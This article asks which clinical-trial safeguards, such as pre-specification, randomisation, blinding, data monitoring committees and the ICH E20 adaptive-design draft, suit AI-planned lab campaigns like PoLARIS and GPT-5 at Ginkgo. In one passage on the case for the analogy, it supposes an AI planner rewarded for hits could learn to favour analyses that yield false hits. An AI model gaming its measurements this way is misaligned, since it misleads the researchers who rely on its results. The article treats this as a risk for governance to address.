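# Clinical trials as a model for governing AI-planned experiments: which safeguards carry over

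## Why would anyone govern AI-planned experiments like clinical trials?

A clinical trial is an experiment that tests whether a treatment works in people and what harm it does. Trials of medicines run under binding rules. Researchers need outside approval before they start, they must write down in advance what would count as success, and independent experts often monitor the data as they come in. A regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then decides whether the evidence is good enough for the medicine to go on sale.

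AI systems now plan experiments too. Such a system, called a planner, chooses an experiment and uses the result to choose the next one. A campaign is a series of experiments chosen in this way towards one goal, such as a better battery electrolyte or a protein that binds to a chosen target. Some campaigns run in a self-driving laboratory, where software chooses the experiments and robots carry out most of them. A campaign's hypothesis space is the set of hypotheses or candidates it may test. The space is open if new ones can be added during the campaign.

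An AI-planned campaign can go wrong in two ways that clinical trial rules are meant to prevent. Other people may act on a result that was due to chance, or a dangerous experiment may go ahead because nobody reviewed it. But those rules were developed for slow experiments on people that test few hypotheses, and whether each rule suits a campaign depends on that rule's purpose.

### One trial, from protocol to approval

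Suppose a company has developed a tablet for high blood pressure. Its earlier trials were exploratory, small studies that looked for a tolerable dose and some sign of an effect. Now it wants to run a confirmatory trial, which tests a stated hypothesis strictly enough for other people to act on the answer. The company is the trial's sponsor, so it takes responsibility for the whole trial. It first writes a protocol, which sets out who may take part, what they will receive and how the statisticians will analyse the results.

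Every medicine trial in the United Kingdom needs authorisation from the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) and a favourable opinion from a research ethics committee before it can start, according to Boult Wade Tennant's *Reform Of The UK Clinical Trial Regulations* (2026). The committee considers whether the risk to participants is reasonable and whether people will learn enough about the trial to give informed consent. Under new regulations that took effect in April 2026, sponsors of lower-risk trials get the MHRA's approval automatically within 14 days, without an assessment, but they still need the ethics committee's favourable opinion.

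The sponsor also lists the trial in a public registry before the first participant joins, stating its planned size and the outcome it will measure. Registration mostly protects people who read the results. If a company runs five trials and publishes only the one that worked, the registry lets outsiders see that the other four existed.

Then a chance procedure assigns each participant to one of the trial's two groups, or arms, which receive either the tablet or a placebo. Without randomisation, doctors might steer their healthier patients towards the new drug, which would make it look more effective than it is. As a second protection, blinding keeps participants, doctors and the sponsor from knowing who is in which arm. A nurse who knows that a patient took the real tablet may read a borderline measurement in the drug's favour without meaning to cheat.

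Even with all this in place, luck can produce a difference between the arms when the tablet does nothing. Declaring an effect where there is none is a Type I error, and statisticians write its probability as α. The usual limit in a confirmatory trial is 0.025 for errors in the treatment's favour, so about one inert tablet in forty would pass. The revised draft guidance on evidence of effectiveness that FDA issued in June 2026 includes some flexibility about results that miss this threshold, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026).

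The limit on α also means little unless the sponsor says beforehand what it will test. An endpoint is an outcome used to judge a trial's treatments, and the main claim rests on the primary endpoint, which here could be the fall in systolic blood pressure after twelve weeks. Suppose the sponsor instead recorded twenty independent outcomes, tested each at 0.025, and reported the best result. For an inert tablet, the chance of at least one apparent benefit would be 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. Pre-specification prevents this by requiring the sponsor to fix its hypotheses, decision rules and analyses before seeing the data it will apply them to.

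Blinding makes it harder to detect harm during a trial. If the tablet is damaging people's kidneys, someone ought to notice before the trial ends, but the sponsor cannot compare the arms without unblinding itself. An independent data monitoring committee (IDMC) can make the comparison instead. Its members are outside experts who see the unblinded interim data and recommend whether to continue, change or stop the trial. They give the sponsor their recommendation but not the data behind it.

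After the trial, the sponsor submits the results to the regulator. US law requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. FDA historically read this as two trials, but in 1997 Congress explicitly allowed it to accept one trial together with confirmatory evidence (Mondaq, *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised "substantial Evidence" Draft Guidance For Drugs*, 2026). Legal commentators disagree about how much further FDA's June 2026 draft guidance goes. According to one Mondaq analysis, the draft shifts the focus from two trials to one trial with supporting evidence, and may shift the burden to FDA to justify asking for a second. According to the other, the draft does not explicitly make a single trial the default, and FDA's review divisions will probably keep considerable discretion.

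On either reading, reviewers weigh the evidence partly by how the trial was designed and run, whether the sponsor specified its analysis in advance, and how it chose its endpoints. This matters to anyone borrowing from the system because the safeguards depend on one another. For example, a sponsor has more reason to fix an endpoint if it knows a reviewer will check it.

Some of this is also required by law. Since 28 April 2026, anyone who conducts or sponsors a medicine trial in the UK must follow the international principles of good clinical practice, as the regulator, the MHRA, explains in *Clinical trials for medicines*. The sponsor's duties under the regulation cover the development and maintenance of computer systems made for the trial.

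### A trial that drops a dose

Unlike the trial described so far, an AI-planned campaign does not follow a fixed course. It more closely resembles a trial with an adaptive design, which allows planned changes based on interim data. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and industry develop common technical guidelines, has drafted a guideline on adaptive designs, E20. FDA published the draft in the United States as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025).

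ICH repeatedly uses the example of a trial that starts with two doses and finishes with one. The numbers in this version are invented. The blood-pressure company has done its dose-finding work but still cannot tell whether 10 mg or 20 mg is better. It randomises 300 people, 100 to each dose and 100 to placebo. After their twelve-week results are in, the trial has an interim analysis, which is an analysis of accumulating data before the experiment is complete. The IDMC reviews the unblinded results and recommends which dose to keep. Another 200 people then join, split equally between that dose and placebo. The trial uses 500 participants instead of the 600 needed for three full arms of 200, and 100 people avoid what was probably the inferior dose.

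The protocol contains a rule for choosing between the doses, perhaps "keep the dose with the larger fall in blood pressure". If both doses work about equally well but the higher one unexpectedly makes people faint, following the rule could mean keeping the worse dose. ICH therefore generally recommends statistical methods that stay valid if the decision departs from the rule, and asks for the plan to outline what might justify a departure. Some methods require strict adherence to the rule, and the protocol has to record this if one is used. So a trial can leave some judgement to its committee and still count as pre-specified.

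This flexibility biases the sponsor's estimates. Suppose the two doses are equally good and the change in blood pressure varies between individuals with a standard deviation of 15 mmHg. The average of 100 people then has a standard error of 1.5 mmHg. One dose will look better by luck, and the trial keeps that one. On average, the larger of two such estimates overstates the true effect by the standard error divided by √π, here about 0.85 mmHg. Adding 100 fresh participants to the chosen arm reduces the overstatement to about 0.4 mmHg. Ordinary significance tests can also become unreliable. ICH notes that the Type I error probability can more than double if a sponsor changes the sample size in response to the interim effect and then analyses the data as though the size had been fixed in advance.

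### What the E20 draft contains, and where it stands

ICH defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications to one or more aspects of the trial" based on an interim analysis of data from the trial's own participants. "Prospectively planned" means that the protocol sets out the possible changes before the trial begins. The definition excludes changes that an IDMC proposes after an unexpected result and changes based entirely on information from outside the trial. Much of what an AI planner does would therefore fall outside it.

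In FDA's edition of the draft there are five key principles, which ICH applies to every type of adaptation and every statistical approach:

1. Adequacy within the development program. The trial has to fit into a sequence of trials. ICH wants few and simple adaptations at the confirmatory stage, and it does not accept an adaptive trial as a general substitute for proper dose-finding beforehand.
2. Adequacy of trial planning. Before the trial starts, the sponsor specifies and justifies when the interim analyses will happen, what may change and by what anticipated rule, and how the statisticians will analyse the outcome.
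3. Limiting the chances of erroneous conclusions. The sponsor controls Type I error with methods that allow for the adaptation. It also has to consider other mistakes, such as missing a real benefit or stopping before there is enough information about safety.
4. Reliability of estimation. The trial should get the size of the effect right as well as its existence, which is where the overstatement in the two-dose example comes in.
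5. Maintenance of trial integrity. People who learn about interim results may change how they behave. If investigators hear that the effect looks small so far, they may take this as proof that the drug has failed, recruit fewer people and lose some of those they have. The trial then ends with unreliable results, and no statistical correction can repair them.

E20 is still a proposal as far as the public record shows. ICH's members endorsed the draft on 25 June 2025, and FDA released it that September with the label it gives to such texts, "Not for implementation". The consultation deadline was 30 November 2025, according to *International Council for Harmonisation (ICH)*, a page of the Swiss regulator, Swissmedic. The ICH assembly adopted a final text in June 2026, but it was an annex to the good clinical practice guideline, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council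 for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals*. The assembly met again in Prague in November 2026. *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs, reports the adoption of a guideline on how drugs keep in storage. Reports of that meeting don't mention E20, so its status since then is unconfirmed and it is safest to treat it as a draft.

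The details may change, because drug companies dislike some of them. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that their main complaint was that sponsors would have to justify choosing an adaptive design, and that this would take more effort than justifying an ordinary one. They praised the guideline overall. In comments that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) collected, ACRO, an association of firms that run trials for sponsors, wrote that industry had long used adaptive designs and that the lack of an international guideline had held back innovation. These groups have a stake in the outcome, but they would rather have the rules than not, even though they have to follow them.

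### The case for the analogy

The argument for applying trial rules to AI-planned campaigns is reconstructed here from the rules themselves, so it is not attributed to any particular author or movement. The sponsor that dropped a dose ran an experiment and used the data to choose what to test next. An AI planner does the same at every step, so its campaigns should share the faults that come with choosing this way. One fault is that picking the best result overstates it, by an amount that can be calculated. The overstatement is a little over half a standard error with two equally good doses, about 1.5 standard errors with ten equally good candidates, and about 3.2 with a thousand, or nearly 5 mmHg in the blood-pressure example. A campaign that reports its best candidate using the same measurement that selected it will have this fault, and with many candidates the overstatement will be larger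 than in a two-dose trial.

Trial rules also guard against wishful thinking by honest sponsors. ICH recommends blinding because it limits both "conscious and unconscious changes in trial conduct", and the unconscious ones are hard to deter with penalties. An AI planner can go wrong in much the same way without hoping for anything. If its developers reward it for finding hits, it may come to favour measurements and analyses that yield hits, whether or not the hits are real. The people who run the laboratory do hope for good results, and they have investors to satisfy or a grant to renew. A planner that picks the experiments, chooses the analysis and decides when to stop has the freedoms that trial rules take away from a sponsor.

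The last reason is that trial statisticians and regulators have already worked through problems that a newcomer would be slow to notice. For example, if a trial enlarges its sample according to the interim effect, anyone who knows the formula and the new sample size can work backwards to the effect, so the blinding fails even though nobody disclosed a result. ICH's suggested remedies include allowing only a few possible sample sizes, so that many different interim results lead to the same change. People writing rules for AI-planned campaigns could start from these known problems instead of rediscovering them through accidents.

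The structural point seems hard to dispute, since the arithmetic of picking winners is the same whether a doctor or a program does the picking. ICH considers its principles relevant to all phases of drug development, although it wrote them mainly for confirmatory trials. One of its reservations about adaptive designs is that adaptation is of little use when participants enrol much faster than their results arrive. This reservation does not apply to campaigns in an automated laboratory that gets its results quickly.

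But the same ICH draft warns sponsors against using more adaptations, or more complicated ones, to replace a sequence of separate trials, partly because they would lose the chance to stop and reflect on what they had learned. The analogy fits less well here, because a campaign consists almost entirely of adaptations. If companies already object to the work of justifying one adaptive design, justifying each round of a campaign in the same way would be unworkable. Trial safeguards also depend on participants who can consent, committees with time to meet, and a regulator whose approval the sponsor needs, and some campaigns will have none of these.

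A laboratory could adopt some clinical trial safeguards without adopting them all, so each one needs its own justification. For example, a laboratory could register its plans without appointing a committee, or limit its false discoveries without asking a regulator for approval.

### Four questions for each safeguard

For any one safeguard, the case comes down to four questions:

1. What does the safeguard protect?
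2. What conditions does it need in order to work?
3. Do those conditions hold in a campaign?
4. If they do not, can something else do the same job?

Randomisation carries over from clinical trials more or less unchanged. It protects a comparison from differences between the groups that have nothing to do with the treatment, and it requires several experimental units and the freedom to assign them by chance. An AI planner that tests protein variants on a plastic plate with 96 small wells has both. The wells along the edge tend to lose water faster than those in the middle, which can change the readings. If the robot fills the plate in the order of the planner's ranking, the top-ranked variants end up side by side along one edge, and the planner may attribute an effect of evaporation to the proteins. Shuffling the positions prevents this and takes a line or two of code.

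Blinding serves two purposes in a clinical trial. The first is to stop participants' expectations from affecting how they feel and whether they stay in the trial, which doesn't apply to AI-planned experiments on proteins because a protein in a well has no expectations. The second is to prevent bias in whoever reads the results, which still matters because a person or an AI system has to read the results of these experiments too.

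## How do AI-planned campaigns run, and which stage of drug development do they resemble?

Randomisation applies within a single experiment, so its use depends little on what the laboratory does next. Other trial safeguards govern who makes the decisions between experiments, what evidence they use, and whether anyone has time to object. Whether those safeguards suit an AI-planned campaign depends on how the planner moves from one experiment to the next.

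### One cycle of a campaign

Suppose a laboratory wants to make the brightest light-emitting crystal it can from a fixed set of ingredients. The numbers in this example are invented. The planner starts with a model that predicts how bright each recipe's crystals would be and how far off that prediction might be. The brightest crystal so far scored 72. The model predicts 70 for recipe A, with a standard deviation of 2, and 65 for recipe B, with a standard deviation of 10.

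Recipe A has the higher predicted brightness, but recipe B is the better choice because its brightness is so uncertain that it could turn out very high. If the predictions follow normal distributions, A has a 16% chance of beating the record and B has a 24% chance. If any failure to beat the record counts as zero, the expected gain is about 0.2 points for A and 1.4 points for B. A planner can rank candidates by either number. Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University picks the experiment with the highest probability of finding the material it wants, according to NC State (2026).

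Recipe B would also teach the planner more, since the planner knows so little about it. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) includes this in a general formula for self-driving laboratories. The planner picks the experiment with the highest value of

expected usefulness + η × expected information − λ × cost − κ × risk

where information means how much the result should reduce the planner's uncertainty about the domain. The weights η, λ and κ set how much each term counts. If η is zero, the planner goes after good results and learns about the domain only by accident. If η is large, it will run experiments that are unlikely to produce a good crystal but would settle which of two explanations is right.

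This formula weighs risk against expected gain, so a large enough gain will outweigh the risk. An ethics committee also weighs risks against benefits, but its members are not the people who want to run the trial. Here the planner weighs them itself, using a value of κ that someone at the laboratory chose. According to the same paper, safety and protocols also restrict which experiments are available. A laboratory can therefore rule out an experiment entirely, which is safer than relying on κ to keep the planner from choosing it.

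Robots now make recipe B, and an instrument measures its brightness as 77. Because the measurement is imprecise, the planner uses Bayes' rule to combine it with its earlier prediction, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain. If such measurements have a standard deviation of 5, the new estimate for B is 74.6. The planner also revises its predictions for similar recipes, and the next cycle begins.

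The planner has treated part of the good reading as luck, which corrects some of the overstatement that comes from selecting the best results. But the correction is only as accurate as the model. If the right standard deviation for the original prediction were 3 instead of 10, the same reading would justify an estimate of only about 68, and B would not hold the record.

Choosing experiments this way helps most in campaigns of moderate length. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how much better self-driving laboratories did than a reference strategy. The reported improvements varied more than a hundredfold, but they consistently peaked at 10 to 20 experiments per dimension (an adjustable quantity such as temperature). For a recipe with six dimensions, that is 60 to 120 experiments. Before then, the model probably has too little data to be much use,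 and long afterwards even a poor strategy will have found some good recipes.

### Who writes the list of hypotheses?

The crystal planner optimised a property that people had chosen, using ingredients they had also chosen. Other planners also generate and revise hypotheses. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, calls such systems "AI Scientists" and distinguishes them from self-driving laboratories, which search a defined experimental domain.

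King traces AI Scientists to Adam and self-driving laboratories to Eve, two robots from his own research. Adam studied the functions of yeast genes. It represented competing hypotheses in logical form and chose experiments that would distinguish between them. Eve worked on early drug discovery, learning from each batch of compounds which ones to screen next. King adds that recent systems increasingly combine the two approaches.

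A laboratory can fully describe a fixed space in advance, but not an open one. A list of ingredients and permitted ranges covers every recipe in a fixed space, even if there are billions. Many newer planners use a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which can propose a new hypothesis at any point.

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes LLM agents with separate commands for proposing a hypothesis, refining it, merging it with another, attaching evidence and recording a verdict. Commands like these make it hard to count the hypotheses. If an agent merges two hypotheses after seeing some results, someone has to decide whether the campaign has tested one hypothesis or three, and whether the old evidence counts towards the merged hypothesis.

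### Three recent campaigns

*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden connected LLMs to a robotic yeast laboratory. Software searched about 60,000 recorded facts about yeast for patterns and linked those patterns to measurements of amino acids inside the cells. This produced 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. One was that yeast cells containing less arginine resist caffeine better.

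The system favoured the hypotheses with the strongest support in earlier data, and the robots ran new experiments on only seven, less than 0.4% of the total. Results from one of the seven, about formic acid, led to an eighth hypothesis not on the original list. This predicted that aminoadipate would protect yeast from the acid, and the robots' experiments showed partial protection. For a ninth hypothesis, the system found relevant measurements in its own database, and the laboratory ran no new experiment.

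Most of the predictions failed in some respect. Each hypothesis predicted that a compound would build up inside the cells and that the cells' resistance would then change. By the team's tally, only the arginine hypothesis got both predictions right and also passed a check against a different amino acid. People prepared stock solutions, moved some plates and files between machines, and reviewed the proposed experiments for safety. Brunnsåker and colleagues suggest that software could eventually take over the safety review.

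PoLARIS, a self-driving laboratory at North Carolina State University, is much closer to the crystal example. It searched for bright, lead-free nanoplatelets, which are sheet-like crystals a few billionths of a metre thick. NC State's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* reports 120 experiments in a single 12-hour campaign. Each experiment took place in a tiny flowing droplet. The researchers chose the starting materials and the objective, and PoLARIS varied the amounts, the temperature and the reaction time.

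The largest of the three campaigns used GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected it to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins using the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. GPT-5 designed plates of reaction mixtures, robots ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. After six rounds in six months, the cheapest mixture made a test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the lowest published figure of $698.

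The number of mixtures the campaign tested is unclear. Smith and colleagues give a total of 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates for the six rounds, but elsewhere in the paper they give 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates. Their counts for the individual rounds add up to 28,008. OpenAI uses the 36,000 figure in its own summary. The discrepancy doesn't change the cost of the cheapest mixture, but a statistician would need to know which total to use when adjusting for the number of attempts.

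Besides loading the machines, people changed the experiment between rounds. After the first round, Ginkgo's staff changed some stock solutions because repeated measurements of the same mixture varied too much. GPT-5 proposed more than 20 additional reagents, and the staff bought those they could find on the market, so the search was no longer limited to the reagents people had originally listed. After the third round, they switched to a different DNA template and improved the cell extract. They then gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper that had set the $698 benchmark. Performance jumped in the fourth round, but so much had changed at once that nobody can say how much of the jump came from better planning.

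A trial with changes like these would not meet the E20 draft's definition of an adaptive design. The new benchmark paper came from outside the campaign, and the staff improved the extract because they had found a better way to make it.

### How different is this from a trial?

The first row of this table describes the invented blood-pressure trial that starts with two doses and drops one. It takes at least 24 weeks because the second group joins only after the first group's twelve-week results are available.

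| | Arms or candidates tested | Main outcome | Cycles | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dose trial | 3 arms | Fall in blood pressure after 12 weeks | 2 | At least 24 weeks, plus recruitment |
| Chalmers yeast system | 8 hypotheses | Yeast growth | 2 | — |
| PoLARIS | 120 recipes | Brightness | Up to 120 | 12 hours |
| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | 29,527 or 36,000 mixtures | Cost per gram of protein | 6 | 6 months |

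The number of candidates is where the gap is widest. GPT-5 and Ginkgo tested about ten thousand times as many mixtures as the trial has arms. But they took about as long as the trial and went through only four more cycles. The Chalmers system went round its loop twice, which is no more than the trial did. (AutoDNA, an automated laboratory for work with DNA, reportedly ran for about 200 hours, but that figure is unconfirmed.)

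Physical work largely determines how fast a campaign runs. Ginkgo's reactions usually had to incubate for 20 hours, and sometimes for 30 when the laboratory was busy, and a better planner could not have shortened that. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes similar limits at the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes new materials and had to correct a prominent 2023 paper about them. The A-Lab works about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, but a jammed rack or a spilled sample can halt it overnight until a graduate student answers an alert. Its staff still set the direction of the research and decide what to test next.

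Some laboratories are far faster. The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, according to the same article. A safeguard that needs time for people to think may therefore suit some campaigns but not others. A committee could meet between GPT-5's rounds, which were about a month apart on average, but PoLARIS's droplets follow each other too quickly for a meeting in between.

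"AI-planned" is a poor guide to which rules a campaign needs. In the Chalmers campaign, an AI system proposed hypotheses, but a small group of people could have read every one that the robots tested. PoLARIS stayed within a space that its researchers had set, but nobody could have reviewed each experiment before it ran. It would be better to base rules on the number of candidates, the time between decisions and whether researchers have set limits on the search space.

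### The objection that this is the wrong stage

All three campaigns look much more like preclinical drug development than like a clinical trial, and Eve's was preclinical work. Before a company gives a new medicine to a patient, it screens large numbers of compounds, improves the promising ones, and tests the best of those in cells and animals. Nobody registers a compound screen in a public registry or appoints an IDMC to monitor it. A drug developer might therefore object that it seems odd to apply trial rules to other people's discovery work when medicine doesn't apply them to its own.

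It is reasonable for medicine to have looser rules for early screening because later stages catch the mistakes. Suppose a company screens 10,000 compounds that all do nothing, using a test that wrongly passes 2.5% of them. It will get about 250 false hits. If it retests those with fresh samples, only about six will pass again. The second round costs little compared with the first, and no patient has taken any of the compounds. Making the company justify each of the 10,000 tests beforehand would cost far more than the errors do.

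A second test helps only if it can catch what the first one missed. Many screens detect a hit by its glow, so a compound that glows by itself will give a false positive both times on the same instrument. Drug development avoids this partly by changing the kind of test as it proceeds, from wells to animals to people. A campaign that runs entirely on one set of instruments doesn't automatically get that benefit.

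### What Good Laboratory Practice covers

Drug developers do face binding rules before the first human trial, but for a narrower purpose. Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) covers the laboratory and animal studies that companies submit to regulators as evidence of safety. FDA issued the American version in 1978, after its inspectors found careless and sometimes fraudulent safety studies. Many other countries follow similar principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

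Under the American regulation, each study must have a written protocol and a study director responsible for all of it. The laboratory must calibrate its equipment, follow written procedures and keep its raw data. A quality assurance unit that is independent of the people running the study must inspect the work. These rules are meant to let an inspector reconstruct years later what the laboratory did.

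GLP leaves out much that trial rules include. It doesn't require an outside committee to approve the study or monitor the interim data. The protocol has to state the statistical methods, but the regulation sets no limit on Type I error, so a study can comply fully and still report a result that arose by chance. The regulation also expressly excludes basic exploratory studies of whether a substance has any potential use, so it would not apply to most campaigns even if their goal were to find drugs.

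Still, GLP may be easier to adapt to a campaign than trial rules. It lets a laboratory change the protocol during a study if the study director documents the change and the reason for it, then signs and dates the record. A planner could log its changes automatically, and the Chalmers system already stores every LLM query and response alongside the experimental results. Finding an equivalent for the study director would be harder, because the person signing has to understand each change, and nobody could review one properly every six minutes.

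### What the E20 draft allows in exploratory trials

The trial rules partly support the objection, because they are looser for early trials in people. A short section of the E20 draft, as published by FDA, allows exploratory trials to include more adaptations than confirmatory ones. The protocol may also describe general principles for adapting instead of a specific rule. The draft's example is a dose-escalation trial, which raises the dose step by step. A statistical model recommends the next dose, and the researchers consider this alongside other information, such as side effects too mild to rule the dose out. The sponsor may also need to take part in interim decisions, which the draft generally discourages in confirmatory trials.

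An AI-planned campaign works in much the same way. A model recommends the next step, people may override it, and the protocol describes the approach without listing every possible step. If regulators can accept this in a trial with human participants, they would have little reason to object to it in an experiment on yeast.

But ICH allows this looser treatment because independent confirmation "will usually follow in one or more separate trials". It also says that an exploratory trial must be reliable enough for the decision it supports, because a badly chosen dose can damage all the work that follows. A campaign given the same freedom therefore needs independent confirmation afterward.

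### When a campaign acts on its own findings

Drug development has a visible break between exploring and confirming. The sponsor stops, writes a new protocol, recruits new participants and asks for approval. In an AI-planned campaign, the same system can go straight from finding something to using it, as when PoLARIS finds a good recipe and switches to manufacturing the material continuously. NC State presents this as an advantage, and for nanoplatelets it probably is, because a buyer would soon notice dim ones. It would be more worrying for a product whose faults take years to appear.

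Campaigns also use their own earlier findings to decide what to test. The Chalmers system's ninth hypothesis was that proline makes yeast less resistant to formic acid. Stored measurements from an earlier experiment, in which proline had served only as a control, counted against it. Brunnsåker and colleagues concluded that the system could give the hypothesis a lower priority and save the cost of a test. That is sensible, but it means that data collected for one purpose can lead a campaign to drop another question without running an experiment designed to answer it. If the old data were misleading, the error might never be found.

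Smith and colleagues did break up the GPT-5 campaign by retesting some of the best mixtures in larger wells and, by hand, in 2-millilitre tubes. The 40% saving comes from the tube results. The cheapest mixture produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the small wells used for GPT-5's search, so the test format made a tenfold difference. The team also tried one of the top mixtures on twelve other proteins, and it produced only six of them in amounts large enough to see on a standard laboratory gel.

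These checks go beyond those in many exploratory studies but fall short of those in a confirmatory trial. The $698 benchmark came from another laboratory's published results, so the headline comparison has no control run alongside the new mixtures. The team also chose the cheapest of several retested mixtures, which brings back a little of the overstatement that retesting was meant to remove. A separate test comparing one chosen mixture with the old one, using an analysis set in advance, would have addressed both problems at a small fraction of the campaign's cost.

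The objection about stages is therefore right for campaigns that search for medicines, because any drug they find must still go through clinical trials before it reaches patients. It is weaker for materials, industrial chemicals and published claims, where there may be no later stage that anyone must complete. A laboratory in one of these fields could run its search as loosely as an exploratory trial, then require a fresh test with a fixed plan before it manufactures a product or passes the result to another campaign as established fact. The stricter requirement would then apply to a few findings instead of thousands of experiments.

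The objection also applies only to false findings. An experiment that could release something toxic or infectious is dangerous the first time a robot runs it, even in exploratory work.

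## Can the plan be fixed in advance when the hypotheses are not yet known?

A laboratory that has finished its search and wants to confirm one candidate can write a plan much as a trial sponsor does, because it knows what it is testing. The search is harder to plan, since nobody can list hypotheses that the planner hasn't generated yet. The laboratory can still fix a good deal before the search starts, but not the same things a sponsor fixes.

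Pre-specification prevents more than testing twenty outcomes and reporting the best. Even with a single outcome, a statistician can choose whether to include patients who missed tablets, whether to adjust for age, and so on. Five such yes-or-no decisions allow 32 defensible analyses of the same data, and trying them until one reaches statistical significance is p-hacking. An honest statistician can introduce the same bias while running only one analysis, if they pick it after looking at the data and because it suits those data.

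### What ICH wants in the plan

In the E20 draft published by FDA, ICH asks sponsors to define every candidate estimand before the trial starts. An estimand is the exact effect a trial is meant to estimate. For the 10 mg blood-pressure tablet, it might be the average difference in blood pressure after twelve weeks between people assigned to 10 mg and people assigned to placebo, including those who stopped taking their tablets. Leaving those people out would give a different estimand and would probably make the drug look more effective. The trial has one candidate estimand for each of its two doses, and the sponsor must define both even though it expects to drop one dose.

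ICH prefers adaptations to be few and simple, which keeps this work manageable, because each added choice multiplies the number of possible trials. A choice between two doses gives two possible trials. If the sponsor may also pick one of three sample sizes and decide whether to restrict enrolment to a subgroup, there are twelve, and the sponsor has to show that its analysis would work for all of them.

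Letting the committee depart from the planned rule for choosing a dose seems to defeat the purpose of having a plan, but it is safe if the sponsor has fixed the right thing. One method that ICH recommends for trials that may change their sample size is to fix how much each stage will count. Suppose the first stage gives a test statistic Z₁, and participants who join later give Z₂. If the tablet does nothing, each follows a standard normal distribution. With equal weights, the final statistic is

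Z = (Z₁ + Z₂) / √2

and the trial succeeds if Z is above 1.96. Now suppose the committee looks at the first stage and decides to triple the second. For an inert tablet, Z₂ still has the same distribution, because it comes from new people and already allows for how many there are. Z therefore does too, whatever reason the committee had. The price is some waste, since the tripled stage counts no more than the first. (A committee that chooses between doses also needs a correction for having had two chances.)

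Other methods do not allow this freedom. For example, a sponsor can commit to stopping if the interim results look poor, which allows it to use a slightly easier threshold for success. If the sponsor continues despite poor results and still uses that threshold, the Type I error probability exceeds the limit. For stopping a trial because of poor results, ICH generally recommends rules that the sponsor can override without exceeding the limit.

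The weighted method works only if the second stage is independent of the first. ICH gives the example of a trial that measures survival. Some people who join in the first stage will die in the second, and if the committee uses early signs about those people to decide what to change, the two stages are no longer independent. A laboratory could make a similar mistake by retesting the same physical sample, because any contamination that helped the sample outperform others in the first test would help it again in the second.

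### Why nobody can write the list of arms

Suppose a laboratory is looking for a catalyst, a material that speeds up a chemical reaction, among mixtures of up to five metals from a list of 20, in steps of 5%. This fixed space contains about 65 million recipes. The laboratory could specify 65 million candidate estimands by writing one formula that defines the effect of every recipe. But a trial sponsor's list of estimands is useful because it is short. A list of 65 million recipes, of which the laboratory will test a few hundred, hardly limits what it can later claim to have been looking for.

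An open space cannot be listed completely in advance, because hypotheses and reagents can be added partway through, as happened at Chalmers and Ginkgo. Listing every path a planner could take is also impractical. A planner that chooses one of 100 experiments in each of ten rounds has 10²⁰ possible paths.

A laboratory that cannot list its experiments in advance can still write down the procedure for choosing them. A planner takes the results so far and returns the next experiment, so fixing the planner fixes which experiment it would choose after any set of results. This works well for a planner with an explicit formula, such as "test the recipe with the largest expected improvement", because an outsider could apply the formula to the recorded data and check each choice.

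With an LLM, the laboratory can fix the model version, the instructions and the settings, but nobody can tell from these what the planner will do next. Even the version may not stay fixed, because providers sometimes change a model's behaviour while keeping its name, as Vaccaro notes in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026). She therefore recommends recording the date of access and archiving complete inputs and outputs. For an LLM planner, the record of what it did has to provide much of the assurance that the rule provides for a simpler planner.

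### An example protocol for a catalyst search

The following protocol is invented. The planner is an LLM that proposes recipes, with a separate statistical model to rank them.

| Item | What the laboratory commits to |
|---|---|
| Question | Can the search find a catalyst that makes more methanol per gram per hour than the standard copper-zinc-alumina catalyst, from carbon dioxide and hydrogen at 220 °C and 30 bar? |
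| Permitted space | Up to five of 20 listed metals, in steps of 5%, on an alumina support. The planner may propose other metals. The responsible chemist may add up to three after a safety review, and must record which results she had seen. |
| Model version | One named LLM and one version of the ranking software, with all instructions and settings attached. If the provider withdraws the LLM, the search pauses and the log marks where a replacement starts. |
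| Selection rule | Each round has 24 runs: the 18 proposed recipes with the largest expected improvement, 4 recipes drawn at random from the permitted space, and 2 runs of the standard catalyst. The robot shuffles their order. |
| Budget | 20 rounds, or 480 runs. Failed runs count. |
| Stopping rule | Stop after round 20, or earlier if five rounds in a row raise the best estimated output by less than 2% in total. A gas alarm stops the search at once. |
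| Log | Every proposal, run, failure, repeat and analysis, in a record that neither the planner nor the staff can edit. |
| Confirmatory test | Take the recipe with the highest estimated output. Make 12 new batches of it and 12 of the standard from new stocks, and test them in random order in a reactor that the search did not use. Whoever reads the results doesn't know which batch is which. |
| Final analysis | A t-test on the 24 batches, with a one-sided α of 0.025. The laboratory repeats a batch only if the reactor fails before giving a reading. It publishes the result either way, and no second recipe gets a test under this protocol. |

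If output varies between batches with a standard deviation of 8% of the standard catalyst's output, the confirmatory test has a little over an 80% chance of detecting a true 10% improvement.

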